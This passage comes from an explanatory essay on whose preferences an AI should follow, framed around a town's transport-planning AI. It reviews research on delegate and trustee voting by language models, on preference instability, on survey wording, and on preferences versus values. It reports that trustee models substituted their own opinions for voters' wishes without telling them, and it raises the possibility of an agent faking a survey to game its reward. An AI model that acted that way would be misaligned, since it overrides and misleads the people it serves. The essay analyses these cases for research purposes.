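These rules were written for human agents, and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) argues against simply applying them to software. It treats agency law as a list of goals to meet and harms to avoid, and points out that computer science has no equivalent of the agent's duty of loyalty. The rules are also hard to apply when the principal is a town. The law allows organisations to be principals, so the council could be one, but the town's 3,000 residents disagree, so they have no single wish that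 the AI could form a reasonable belief about.

### Acting for a reason

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, distinguished conforming to a reason, which is doing what it supports, from complying with it, which is doing so for that reason. A council officer who adds the bus because residents want it complies with their preference, while a colleague who adds it because his brother drives buses and needs the overtime only conforms to it.

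The brother's overtime is another lucky match, and tracking already deals with it. A harder case is an officer who gets a bonus whenever an accurate survey shows that residents are getting what they want. Her decisions would follow every change in their preferences, and a photograph would not fool her, because it would not change the survey's result. Yet she acts for the money. Residents have no cause for complaint while the arrangement lasts, but they should worry if she gets the chance to fake the survey.

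People disagree about whether an AI can have a reason at all. One reply is to ask only whether it behaves as if the preference were a reason. An AI that did so would weigh residents' wish for a late bus against cost and safety. It would give the wish less weight if it learned that residents had misread the timetable, and it would act the same way in months when nobody was running a poll.

*The Phantom Agent* (2026) argues that the law can treat an AI's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes without regarding the AI as a person or as conscious. This is good support for treating an AI as if it acted for a reason when a court has to assign responsibility, but weaker support for the idea that it really does, since courts may have practical grounds for treating conduct as intentional even when it isn't.

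Someone who thinks that acting for a reason requires understanding will not accept the reply. They can say that a system might imitate the conscientious officer flawlessly without understanding why the bus matters to Ruth. It is hard to see what observation could settle the disagreement.

The town may not need to settle this question. People can test each part of the "as if" pattern by changing the cost, correcting a misunderstanding or switching off the poll. The reasons answer then becomes a more thorough kind of tracking that includes looking for the point where the bonus and the residents' wishes diverge. Asking the AI for its reason is a much weaker test, because a language model can write "because residents want it" beside any plan.

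### Delegates and trustees

Tracking also leaves open which preference the AI should track. Ruth's answer to the poll may differ from what she would choose on reflection, and either may differ from what is good for her. People have long argued about the same choice in politics, where a delegate does what constituents say they want and a trustee does what he or she judges to be in their interest. Edmund Burke, the best-known defender of trustees, told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would be betraying them.

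*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two roles in language models. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans who varied in income, party, religion and other traits. Four models then voted on behalf of each person: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and their smaller versions, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku.

Ten of the policy topics were contested, including immigration, abortion, the minimum wage and universal healthcare. Experts largely agree on five others: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, vaccination, free trade and fluoride in water. The researchers worded each proposal in two opposite ways, such as raising immigration and limiting it.

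As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored how good a "yes" and a "no" result would be for the person, from 0 to 100, in the short term and the long term. A formula combined the scores, and the option with the higher total got the vote:

U = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

A second version scored six five-year periods and gave later ones less weight. The researchers also asked each model to assess every policy without reference to any voter, and called this assessment the model's default.

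One imaginary voter, Maria, is a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude voted against universal healthcare. As her trustee, it scored "yes" at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and "no" at 75 in the short term and 50 in the long term, so it votes "yes" whenever the long term gets more than half the weight.

On the contested topics, trustees that favoured the long term voted in line with the models' own defaults more often than delegates did.

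| Model | Delegate votes matching the model's default | Long-term trustee votes matching it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

The defaults leaned liberal, so the change mainly affected conservatives. Among Republican profiles, the share of votes that matched the default rose from 19% to nearly 62%. Among Democrats it fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. Profiles with incomes under $50,000 also shifted much more than those with incomes over $100,000.

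These figures also give a rough test of whether the votes tracked the voter. The gap between delegates for Democrats and delegates for Republicans was 73 percentage points, while the gap between their trustees was 24, so the voter's party made far less difference to how a trustee voted. That would be fine if Democrats and Republicans have similar interests despite their political differences, but on abortion or immigration it is at least as likely that the model was substituting its own opinion.

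On the five topics with expert agreement, trustees mostly moved towards the expert view. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off in which trustees make better-informed decisions on settled questions but more biased ones on open questions.

The evidence for the bias is stronger than the evidence for the benefit. The models' defaults already agreed with the experts on almost every topic, so a trustee that voted its own opinion would have produced the same improvement. To separate expertise from opinion, the researchers would have needed topics on which a model's default was wrong.

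Sometimes the vote changed because GPT-4o was judging a person's welfare instead of predicting their choice, not because it was thinking further ahead. Margaret, another imaginary Republican, is in poor health and supports her family. As her delegate, GPT-4o voted against a universal pension. As her trustee, it scored the pension higher in both the short and the long term, so it would have voted "yes" at any value of α.

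GPT-4o mini had a more basic problem, as it seems to have scored almost any proposal as beneficial. As a trustee, it cast 97% of its votes for raising tariffs and, when the question was reversed, 100% for keeping them low. Fulay and colleagues suspect that the model was not capable enough for the task. That does not explain GPT-4o's votes on immigration, which moved towards that model's default under both wordings.

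Because GPT-4o invented the voters, the experiment can't show whether the delegates predicted real votes or whether the trustees served anyone's real interests. The researchers suggest asking people whether they would endorse a trustee's reasoning once they understood the trade-off. They also think that a system that overrides what people say they want should tell them so. Margaret's party and principles favoured a "no" vote, and a record of her vote alone would not show that the model had departed from them.

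## Do quick answers report a preference that people already hold?

Ruth may have had an opinion about the transport plan before the poll appeared on her phone, or she may have formed one in the few seconds it took to tap "approve". The difference matters to an AI that treats her tap as evidence, because an opinion formed on the spot can depend on how the app asks the question.

On the settled view, people already hold a preference and their answer reports it. Answers can be slightly off, but the errors should fall on both sides of the true preference, and different ways of asking should give about the same result. On the constructed view, people work out an answer when asked, using whatever comes to mind, so changing the question should shift their answers in a consistent direction. Both views can be right about the same person. Ruth surely has a settled opinion about the bus she takes to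 work, but probably has none about which tarmac the council should buy.

### Answers without opinions

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same Americans gave to policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. According to the encyclopedia entry *Philip Converse*, the answers on some issues were so inconsistent that people seemed to be responding almost at random. Converse proposed that the public consists of people with real, unchanging views and people who pick an answer at random each time.

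Converse's model implies that anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was guessing, so their 1958 answers should not help predict their 1960 answers. The interview data fitted this prediction closely on a question about the government's role in electric power and housing. In a 1970 essay, Converse called such guessed answers "non-attitudes".

In *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (1974), other researchers analysed the same interviews and rejected the claim that only 20 to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, partly because people who hold an attitude can still give different answers over time.

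Both readings are possible because switching has more than one explanation. Suppose the town asks residents about a late bus twice, a month apart, and 15% change their answer. Perhaps 30% of residents have no opinion and answer at random, so half of them switch, while the other 70% never do. Or perhaps everyone has an opinion but has about an 8% chance of giving the wrong answer each time. If residents are evenly divided on the bus, the town would have to ask at least four times to tell these explanations apart, because both predict the same results for three polls.

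### One pair of bets, two rankings

Asking the same question again can show that answers vary. To find out whether the form of a question changes people's preferences, researchers have to ask about the same thing in two ways. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, did this with pairs of gambles. One gamble in each pair, the "P bet", had the higher probability of winning, and the other, the "$ bet", had the larger prize. With invented numbers, the procedure works like this:

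1. **Choose.** A participant sees a P bet with a 90% chance of winning £4, next to a $ bet with a 30% chance of winning £12. Each is worth £3.60 on average. She picks the P bet.
2. **Bid.** Later she sees each bet on its own and puts a price on it, such as the least she would accept to sell it. She asks £3.50 for the P bet and £5 for the $ bet.
3. **Compare.** Her choice ranks the P bet higher, but her prices rank the $ bet higher.

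In three experiments with 261 male undergraduates, people who chose the bet with the better odds often put a higher price on the bet with the larger payoff. Carelessness doesn't explain this well, because the researchers had designed the pairs of bets to produce this pattern. An earlier study had found that people's prices depended mainly on the payoffs, and their choices mainly on the odds.

Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that a person naming a price for a bet starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it down for the chance of losing, so the prize strongly influences the price. Choosing between two bets offers no such starting point. They add that one need not call the behaviour irrational.

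In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a version of the experiment in a Las Vegas casino and found the same reversals among experienced gamblers playing with real money.

This is strong evidence for the constructed view, at least when two options are close in value. The reversal wouldn't happen if the P bet offered a 90% chance of £4 and the $ bet a 1% chance of £5, since people would rank the P bet first under any sensible way of asking. But a council most needs guidance when the options are close. The town's app asks residents to approve one plan at a time, which resembles pricing a single bet. If it asked them to choose between two plans, an AI could learn a different ranking from the same people, even if they answered honestly both times.

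### The same patients, many times over

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested how often people give the same answer when they face the same moral question again. Each question described two imaginary patients who needed a kidney, and participants chose which of them should get the only one available. Participants were asked 60 questions in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions were repeated in every session, with the details in a new order to make them harder to recognise. The researchers used data from 19 of the 30 people recruited for one study and 52 of the 82 recruited for another, because the rest answered too few questions.

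When nearly everyone agreed on a patient, individuals also gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time. On controversial questions, they departed from it 10 to 18% of the time, according to the paper's summary. For the four questions that clearly divided participants, the averages ranged from 10% to 14%.

People's answers don't seem to have varied because they pressed the wrong button or rushed. In the larger study they had to confirm each choice, and on the repeated questions they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. On one controversial question they took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. Answers varied most when the two patients scored almost equally on the person's own priorities, which the researchers estimated from all of that person's choices.

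Someone who thinks two patients have equal claims could choose differently on different occasions and still have a settled view. Boerstler and colleagues accept that this could explain inconsistent choices, but point out that the patients would care which of them was chosen.

The repeats also show that neither simple explanation of the town's switching fits everyone. On each controversial question in the larger study, between 15 and 23 people never changed their answer, while three or four split theirs almost evenly.

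The researchers also fitted statistical models to people's answers and compared the models' predictions. Predictions from models of one person in two different sessions matched about 80% of the time, and those from models of two different people matched 73% of the time. This small gap understates how consistent people are with themselves, because each single-session model was fitted to far fewer answers than the models of different people, which used all of a person's sessions. Even for an artificial participant that followed fixed rules, predictions from different sessions' models matched only 89% of the time.

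### A larger study

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with many more people. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, and the results cover only those 404. Sessions lasted about 22 minutes and came roughly two days apart. Each contained 60 comparisons between patients, who differed in eight respects, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes.

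Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. In two of these, seven of the eight details favoured the same patient. In the other four, the details were evenly split between the patients. On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often in the evenly split comparisons.

A figure of 20% is higher than it sounds. The researchers defined a person's usual answer as the one they gave more often, so at most 50% of that person's answers could differ from it. If someone tossed a coin every time, only about 34 to 38% would differ on average over the six to ten repeats in this study, so the average participant's 20% was more than half the rate expected from chance.

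Keswani and colleagues then tested how well AI models could predict people's choices. They split participants at the median on two measures: how often a person's answers changed, and how much a model fitted to those answers changed between sessions. That put 147 people in the stable half on both measures and 153 in the unstable half on both. The other 104 were stable on only one.

Prediction errors were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both, depending on the model. The 16-point gap came from a model trained separately on each person's answers. The 5-point gap came from GPT-2, an older language model, trained on everyone's answers together. Pooling the answers narrowed the gap, but GPT-2 made more errors than the individual models for every group.

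Some of the extra error is unavoidable, because a model that always gives the same answer to a question can't match a person whose answer varies. But in three of the four tests, errors for people unstable on both measures also increased as more questions passed since training. That suggests some of these people were gradually changing how they decided, as well as wavering from one question to the next.

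### A changed mind or a tired one

Suppose Ruth gives the kidney to a parent of four on Monday, and on Friday gives it to the other patient, who would live longer. Friday's answer is the better guide to what she wants if she spent the week thinking about it, but Monday's is better if she was rushing through her fifth survey on Friday. If she can't decide between them, the most accurate record is a tie, and neither answer should count for much.

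Choices alone often can't show which of these happened. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, people whose answers were stable tended to rely on fewer details as the sessions went on, putting more weight on the ones they cared about most. A developer should discount their later answers if they were tired and looking for a shortcut, but give those answers extra weight if they had worked out what they thought. The choices would look the same in both cases, so the researchers recommend asking people for their reasons as well.

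The time between sessions can partly distinguish changes of mind from lapses of attention, because only changes of mind should last. If many people had been changing their minds, models of the same person should have agreed less when the sessions were further apart. Agreement did fall with time, but the correlation was only −0.12. Most of the inconsistency over a few days therefore seems to have been temporary, though people may well change their minds more over several years.

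The cause also affects which questions to ask next. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people answering a program that chose each new question based on their previous answers. One version learned faster than asking questions at random, even when the simulated people wavered between options they valued almost equally. But when the simulated people changed their values drastically and the cases had many details, it did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because it still relied on answers that no longer applied.

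### What random noise does to a count

An AI that acts on a tally might not need to worry about every wavering resident, because random errors partly cancel out. Suppose 52% of residents have a settled preference for a late bus, and each resident gives the wrong answer 15% of the time, independently of everyone else. The poll picks up 85% of the supporters and 15% of the opponents:

0.85 × 52% + 0.15 × 48% = 51.4%

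If people give the wrong answer with probability e, the majority's lead over 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2e. On average, these errors narrow a majority but can't turn it into a minority unless people are wrong more than half the time.

| Settled support | Measured with 6% wrong answers | With 15% | With 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 51.8% | 51.4% | 51.2% |
| 60% | 58.8% | 57% | 56% |
| 80% | 76.4% | 71% | 68% |

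A narrower lead is harder to detect. If the town's 3,000 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 1.8 percentage points. A result of 52% would be just outside that margin, but 51.4% would be inside it. Polling about twice as many people would shrink the margin enough to detect a 51.4% majority.

In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, one patient won 52.9% of all choices on one question. Individuals departed from their usual answer to it about 14% of the time, and the researchers argue that this instability makes it hard to be certain which patient the majority prefers. But if such departures were equally likely whichever patient people usually chose, they would have shrunk the lead, and support based on usual answers would be about 54%. A better reason for doubt is that only 52 people took part, far too few to distinguish 52.9% from a tie.

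The result also depends on both sides making errors equally often, which they may not. Suppose supporters of the late bus are lukewarm and give the wrong answer 20% of the time, while opponents feel strongly and do so 10% of the time. The same 52% majority then shows up as 46.4%. The errors might not be independent either. If the poll goes out the morning after a bus breaks down, thousands of annoyed people may err in the same direction.

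### When the form of the question picks the winner

Polling more people makes the result more precise, but it doesn't correct a bias caused by the question's wording. If the wording turns five in every hundred residents from "yes" to "no", the poll will show about 47% answering "yes" instead of 52%, whether the town asks 3,000 people or 3 million.

The Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars with failed brakes, made its many visitors choose one group to save in each dilemma. Their answers suggested that people want cars to favour women over men, the young over the old and high-status people over low-status people. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether the form of the question produced these answers. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to two versions of a simpler survey. One offered a choice between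 two groups, and the other added the option of treating both groups equally.

When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women, but when they could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did. The participants in the two versions were comparable, so the 87.7% probably came mostly from people who would have preferred to ignore gender and used it only because they had to pick somebody. An AI trained on the two-option answers would learn a strong rule to save women, which almost nobody wanted. More visitors would not have corrected this, because they too would have had only two options.

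Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who created the Moral Machine, objected in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) that the new survey also steered people. The first two options described whom the car would "kill", while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. It would be just as accurate to say that the car would "indiscriminately kill" both groups, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had used more neutral wording in a follow-up study, and support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

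Even so, 92.6% of people in the follow-up wanted cars to ignore gender, and 84.7% wanted them to ignore status. The exception was lawfulness, where 53.1% wanted cars to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished answers from 585,531 visitors, who had moved sliders to show how much each feature should count. The midpoint, which meant equal treatment, was the most common position for gender but not for age, where most people still favoured the young. But each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced where people left it, much as the size of the prize influenced the price of a bet.

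The case against using the two-option answers is convincing for gender and status, because people preferred equal treatment both in Bigman and Gray's surveys and on the sliders. It is still in doubt for age, because about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, whereas the slider users did not. Awad and colleagues say the two methods may measure one stable set of preferences in different ways, or may bring out inconsistent preferences that "have yet to be solidified".

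Questions about AI policy can have the same problem. For its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about a proposal to make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund. Support was 69% among a random half who read that "a Senator" had proposed it, and 64% among the rest, who read that the senator was Bernie Sanders. The 5-point gap could be chance, because Verasight's margin of error is 2.8 percentage points for the full sample and would be about twice that for a difference between the two halves.

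The gap was larger among Republicans. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 59% of them supported the proposal without Sanders's name and 48% with it. Adding the name therefore reduced Republican support to below half, although figures for a subgroup are less precise.

Neither version let people say that they had no opinion, so anyone who had never thought about the stock proposal had to support it, oppose it or skip the question. When the same survey asked whether people trusted the government or the AI company Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation. That question concerned a particular dispute, so the share without an opinion on the stock proposal may be quite different.

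It isn't obvious which wording was fair. A sponsor's name can trigger party loyalty, but it is also useful information about how the policy might work and who would push it through. Sanders cited the 69% as support for "my bill", according to the trading platform Webull, although that figure came from the question that left out his name.

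## How do preferences differ from values?

Suppose the town fixes its poll. The wording is neutral, people have time to think, and they would give the same answers next month. The AI now has a reliable record of what Ruth prefers, but some of her preferences may fall short of her own values.

Preferentists hold that an AI can do right by Ruth by satisfying her preferences, or an improved version of them. Their critics think that preferences are evidence of something else, and that an AI should aim at that instead.

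### The case for following preferences

Ruth knows her shifts, her knees and her neighbours better than any planner does, and she has to live with the timetable. An AI that gives her what she prefers leaves the judgement with her. To give her what is good for her instead, it would need a theory of what is good, and preferentists have reason to worry about who would write it. When Fulay and colleagues had language models vote for people's long-term interests, the votes on contested topics moved towards the models' own opinions.

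Economists also make an argument from welfare, summarised in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026). If people become better off as they get more of what they prefer, a council can judge a policy by how well it satisfies preferences, without deciding what well-being is.

Preferences are also easier to observe than well-being or dignity. Gabriel notes that an AI can collect data on behaviour, learn from it what nobody wants, and respond in real time. Preferences needn't be selfish, either. If Ruth prefers a town where her neighbours can get around without a car, a preferentist counts that too. This makes the view hard to refute, because when someone objects that people also care about something else, such as fairness, a preferentist can almost always reply by counting that as a preference too.

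### Where preferences mislead

The simplest problem is that a preference can rest on a false belief. Ruth wants more buses on route 4 because she thinks it goes to the hospital where her mother is staying, but the route changed in March and no longer goes there. More buses would satisfy her preference without helping her visit her mother.

People can also stop wanting what they cannot have. The philosopher Jon Elster named his book on the subject *Sour Grapes* (1983), after the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Gabriel quotes a related point about poverty from the economist Amartya Sen, that someone who has known little but misfortune "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than someone from a richer background. In the town, a district that lost its buses twenty years ago might now rank buses last because its residents have arranged their lives around not having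 any. An AI that followed the ranking would spend the money where the service is already good. But adaptation isn't always a mistake. A runner who takes up the piano after an injury may have chosen well, and Elster distinguished such deliberate changes from the fox's.

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt describes a drug addict who wants the drug and also wants not to want it. He calls a desire about one's own desires "second-order". A milder case is a man who drives 600 metres to the shop every day but wishes he were the sort of person who walked. An AI that learned only from his trips would miss that wish and build him more parking.

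A person may want to lose a craving merely because it is expensive. In *What Is Human Agency?* (1977), Charles Taylor distinguished this weighing of costs and inclinations from "strong evaluation", in which people judge a desire itself as worthy or unworthy. Suppose Ruth is tempted to vote for moving the noisy bus depot to a poorer street. She may think the wish is shabby, and she would think so even if it were her strongest. A record of how much she wants each outcome would omit that judgement.

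People may answer differently as consumers and as citizens. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), Mark Sagoff describes asking his students about a ski resort that Disney had planned for Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few wanted to visit the valley as it was, and most would have gone to the resort, but nearly all thought it would be wrong to build it. Ticket sales would have recorded only what they wanted as consumers.

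A preferentist can accept much of this. The students had a preference about skiing and another about public land, and a better question would have revealed both. Taylor's case is harder for a preferentist to explain, because Ruth's objection to her own wish is about what it would be right to want, and counting or ranking her wishes doesn't capture that.

### One request, six targets

"Do what people want" can therefore mean several things. Gabriel distinguishes six targets designers might give an AI. Suppose Ruth tells the council's AI, "Put a parking space outside my house." Her driveway takes up half the kerb, and a disabled neighbour parks on the other half.

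| Target | What the AI does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructions:** what she says | Paints a parking space across her own driveway | Literal obedience can defeat the point of the request |
| **Expressed intentions:** what she means | Gives her the neighbour's half of the kerb | People can intend foolish or harmful things |
| **Revealed preferences:** what her behaviour suggests she prefers | Gives her a space at the station, where she parks five days a week | People make bad choices, adapt to deprivation and sometimes wish others harm |
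| **Informed preferences:** what she would want if she were rational and informed | Gives her a permit for a new car park behind her house, which she hasn't heard about | Someone has to correct the preferences she shows, and a well-informed person can still want to do harm |
| **Interests:** what is objectively best for her | Gives her a space ten minutes away, because her doctor wants her to walk more | Something can be in her interest without her having a right to it |
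| **Values:** what the AI morally ought to do, as she or society defines it | Refuses to take the neighbour's space | People disagree about the principles and about who should choose them |

The first target requires almost no judgement from the AI. By the fifth, the AI needs a view about Ruth's health that she may not share, which is the paternalism that preferentists fear.

Gabriel favours the last target, partly because principles can combine the others. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for instance, lets people do as they wish unless they would harm someone else. An AI that applied it here would carry out Ruth's intention wherever the kerb was free, but leave the neighbour's space alone. Gabriel adds that an AI can in practice only follow people's beliefs about value, whether or not those beliefs are true. So he thinks the main task is to find principles that people with different moral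 views can accept as fair.

### Preferences as products of values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to using preferences as the basis of alignment, not just to relying on them in cases where they mislead. They think a ranking of options leaves out too much.

They begin by arguing that a preference contains little information. "Late bus over crossing" ranks two options without giving a reason. Philosophers call such a concept thin. Thick concepts, such as "honest", "cruel" or "healthy", both describe and judge something. Suppose two residents rank the late bus first, one because cleaners need a safe way home from night shifts, the other because he likes to stay at the pub. If the council considered replacing the bus with free taxis for night workers, the first would probably welcome the change and the second would not, but an AI that had stored only their rankings could not predict this.

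Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model of how people get from values to a choice:

1. **Evaluate.** Ruth judges the bus and the crossing separately on safety, on fairness to shift workers and on cost.
2. **Commensurate.** She weighs those judgements against each other, as far as she can.
3. **Decide.** She acts on the resulting order.

The second step can fail. One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Some people will prefer neither option without regarding the two as equal. A utility function, which gives every option a number, cannot represent this. If neither number is higher, they must be the same:

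U(stay) = U(move)

A standard argument in philosophy then adds a small bonus to one side:

U(move with an extra £100) > U(move) = U(stay)

If someone values two options equally, adding £100 to one should make her prefer it. But £100 is unlikely to settle the choice for someone torn between freedom and security. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, and think a good assistant would help the person understand the options and leave the choice to her. An AI that mistook the gap for a tie might simply pick the option with the extra £100.

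Preferences also depend on the setting and change over time. The contractors who ranked answers for Ouyang and colleagues judged how well each answer met the researchers' criteria, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, rather than their own wishes as users. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that RLHF already trains systems to meet standards for a particular job, although its developers describe it as matching people's preferences.

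They want developers to do this deliberately. In their view, an AI should follow norms that suit its social role, and the people it affects should negotiate those norms. A personal assistant, for example, should admit uncertainty about what its user wants, put her deeper values ahead of a passing request, and refuse to hurt others for her. The town's AI acts as a transport planner, so residents might agree that it must publish its reasons and never cut the only route to the hospital. The monthly poll would still inform the choices those rules leave open.

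The difference between preferences and values shows when a majority wants something that belongs to someone else. In another of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories. If the developer decides by adding up those answers, the chatbot will generate the stories. Under a negotiated norm, copyright holders might have a veto, however many users want the stories.

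People may not agree on the norms either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, plausibly, that agreeing on a few rules is easier than agreeing on a ranking of every outcome. They also suggest that an AI could follow norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. This reply is weaker, because somebody still has to estimate what people would accept, and that estimate is no easier to check than an estimate of a hypothetical preference.

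### Thicker values and a fixed floor

In 2026 most influential alignment research still seemed to treat preferences as values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% did not specify whose values they referred to.

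The 82% may partly reflect how the papers were chosen. The researchers started from four well-known papers, including those by Christiano and colleagues and by Ouyang and colleagues, and collected papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. All four train models on human preferences, so the sample was likely to contain a lot of work that does the same. The 79% depends on readers' judgements of whether a paper defined value. Pairs of readers agreed about 75% of the time, but much of that agreement could have arisen by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.22, compared with 0.47 on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles. The study is good evidence that a prominent line of research rarely discusses the distinction, but weaker evidence about alignment research as a whole.

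In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) try to give developers an alternative to preferences. They argue that a preference ordering mixes values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. If someone puts career before family, her recorded preference is the same whether she is ambitious or afraid of what her parents will think.

One argument is that writing values down as text doesn't solve the problem, because people can write anything. A public exercise in writing principles for a chatbot produced "The AI should be fun", which gives a developer almost no guidance. Other people contribute political slogans, which may express a considered position or only show which side the writer is on.

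Their alternative is a "thick model of value", which restricts what can count as a value without deciding which values are right. They compare it to a grammar, which limits how people form sentences but not what they say. One rule would exclude anything a person wants only as a means to something else. If Ruth says she values a shorter commute, an interviewer would ask what she wants the extra time for. If she answers "being home when my son gets back from school", that could go into the model instead of the commute. Other rules might require that a value has guided real decisions, or that a new value corrects a recognisable fault in an old one.

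This would help with new options, since the AI would know why Ruth wanted the shorter commute and could look for other ways to get her home by four. But Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the work is still mostly theoretical, with few systems in use. The grammar also isn't neutral, because a rule that excludes wealth as merely a means settles a question on which some people disagree, even after plenty of reflection.

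*Full-Stack Alignment* and the earlier paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues both assume that people will arrive at decent norms, given the right process. The position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) does not. It separates the legitimacy of the process that produces a norm from the quality of the norm. Suppose the town holds an open and fair assembly, which votes to let drivers turn away passengers from one estate. The rule would be bad even though the vote might be legitimate.

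Kazeev and Phan think an AI should not absorb some widely held views. According to surveys they cite, about 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon say that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. They describe tolerance of corruption as a rational response to bad institutions, but fear that an AI adapted to local opinion would help people arrange bribes and so keep those institutions going.

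They propose a "floor" that no preference can override. An AI should solve people's problems competently while staying accurate, honest and within the law. Above the floor, it can adapt to local views on matters such as how to balance growth and conservation. The distinction between legitimacy and quality is sound, and anyone who relies on a vote needs it. The floor helps less with the town's everyday choices. The late bus and the crossing are both honest, lawful and competent uses of £6 million, so the AI would still need to find out which one residents care about more.

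### Preferences after correction

Preferentists can answer most of these objections by idealising the preferences, so that the AI follows what people would want under better conditions. Ruth's mistake about route 4 disappears once she has the new map. In the district without buses, the AI follows what residents would want if they had grown up with a good service. It acts on the addict's wish to be free of the craving, and on what Sagoff's students think the government should do with the valley instead of what tickets they would buy. Even Ruth's shame about the depot can count, as a preference about what sort of person to be.

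The reply works, but somebody has to choose the conditions. Edelman and colleagues point out that a theory of preferences cannot define "full information" or identify the circumstances that distort a choice. Doing either requires a view about what matters, which the theory was supposed to make unnecessary. Gabriel adds that information does not make people kind. A resident who wants the depot next to a family he dislikes may want it there even more after a noise survey shows how much it would disturb them.

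A person's preferences can also change without becoming better informed. Suppose Ruth dislikes the idea of cycling to work, and would still dislike it after reading everything about it. But if she cycled for three months, she would love it and be glad she had started. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this genuine value change, and argue that the later preference is no better informed or more rational than the earlier one. One could count the three months of cycling as a kind of information, but then an AI could justify pushing people into almost anything they would come to like, including things that are bad for them.

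The critics of preferentism face the same difficulty. Edelman and colleagues must decide what counts as a value, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues must say which agreements are fair. Kazeev and Phan defend their floor partly as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want, which is very close to an idealised preference.

It is therefore more useful to ask how far a correction goes beyond what people could confirm. The town can give residents the accident figures, wait a week and ask again. If the AI predicted that most of them would switch to the crossing, the second poll will show whether it was right. Nobody can run that check on what residents of the district without buses would want if they had grown up differently. The AI might still be right about them, and ignoring the problem would leave them without buses. But the council should treat the prediction as an argument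 it has to defend to the district, not as a finding about what the district wants.

### Clicks and stated wishes

The gap between behaviour and reflective judgement is widest where a system learns from engagement (clicks, replies and time spent). Edelman and colleagues describe how a person's wish to connect with others becomes an engagement score for the software that picks posts, then a count of daily users for the company, and finally quarterly revenue for investors, which reflects little of the original wish.

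Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modelled the problem in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). Their user has an impulsive side, which responds to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective side, which cares about how the time was spent. The reflective side may decide to open the app, but the impulsive side can keep the user there.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. The first post Ruth sees each evening is news from a friend, worth 6 points to her on reflection. Every further post is worth −1 point, because she would rather be asleep. After each post, she impulsively reads another with probability p, so she reads 1 / (1 − p) posts on average.

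| Feed | Chance of reading on (p) | Average posts read | Value to Ruth on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 50% | 2 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| Gripping | 90% | 10 | 6 − 9 = −3 |

The gripping feed gets five times the engagement and leaves Ruth worse off than if she had never opened the app. A feed full of excellent posts could also have kept her reading for ten posts, so the number she read doesn't show which kind of feed she had. If Ruth foresees the lost evenings, she may delete the app, and a company that tracked only the length of her visits would have had no warning.

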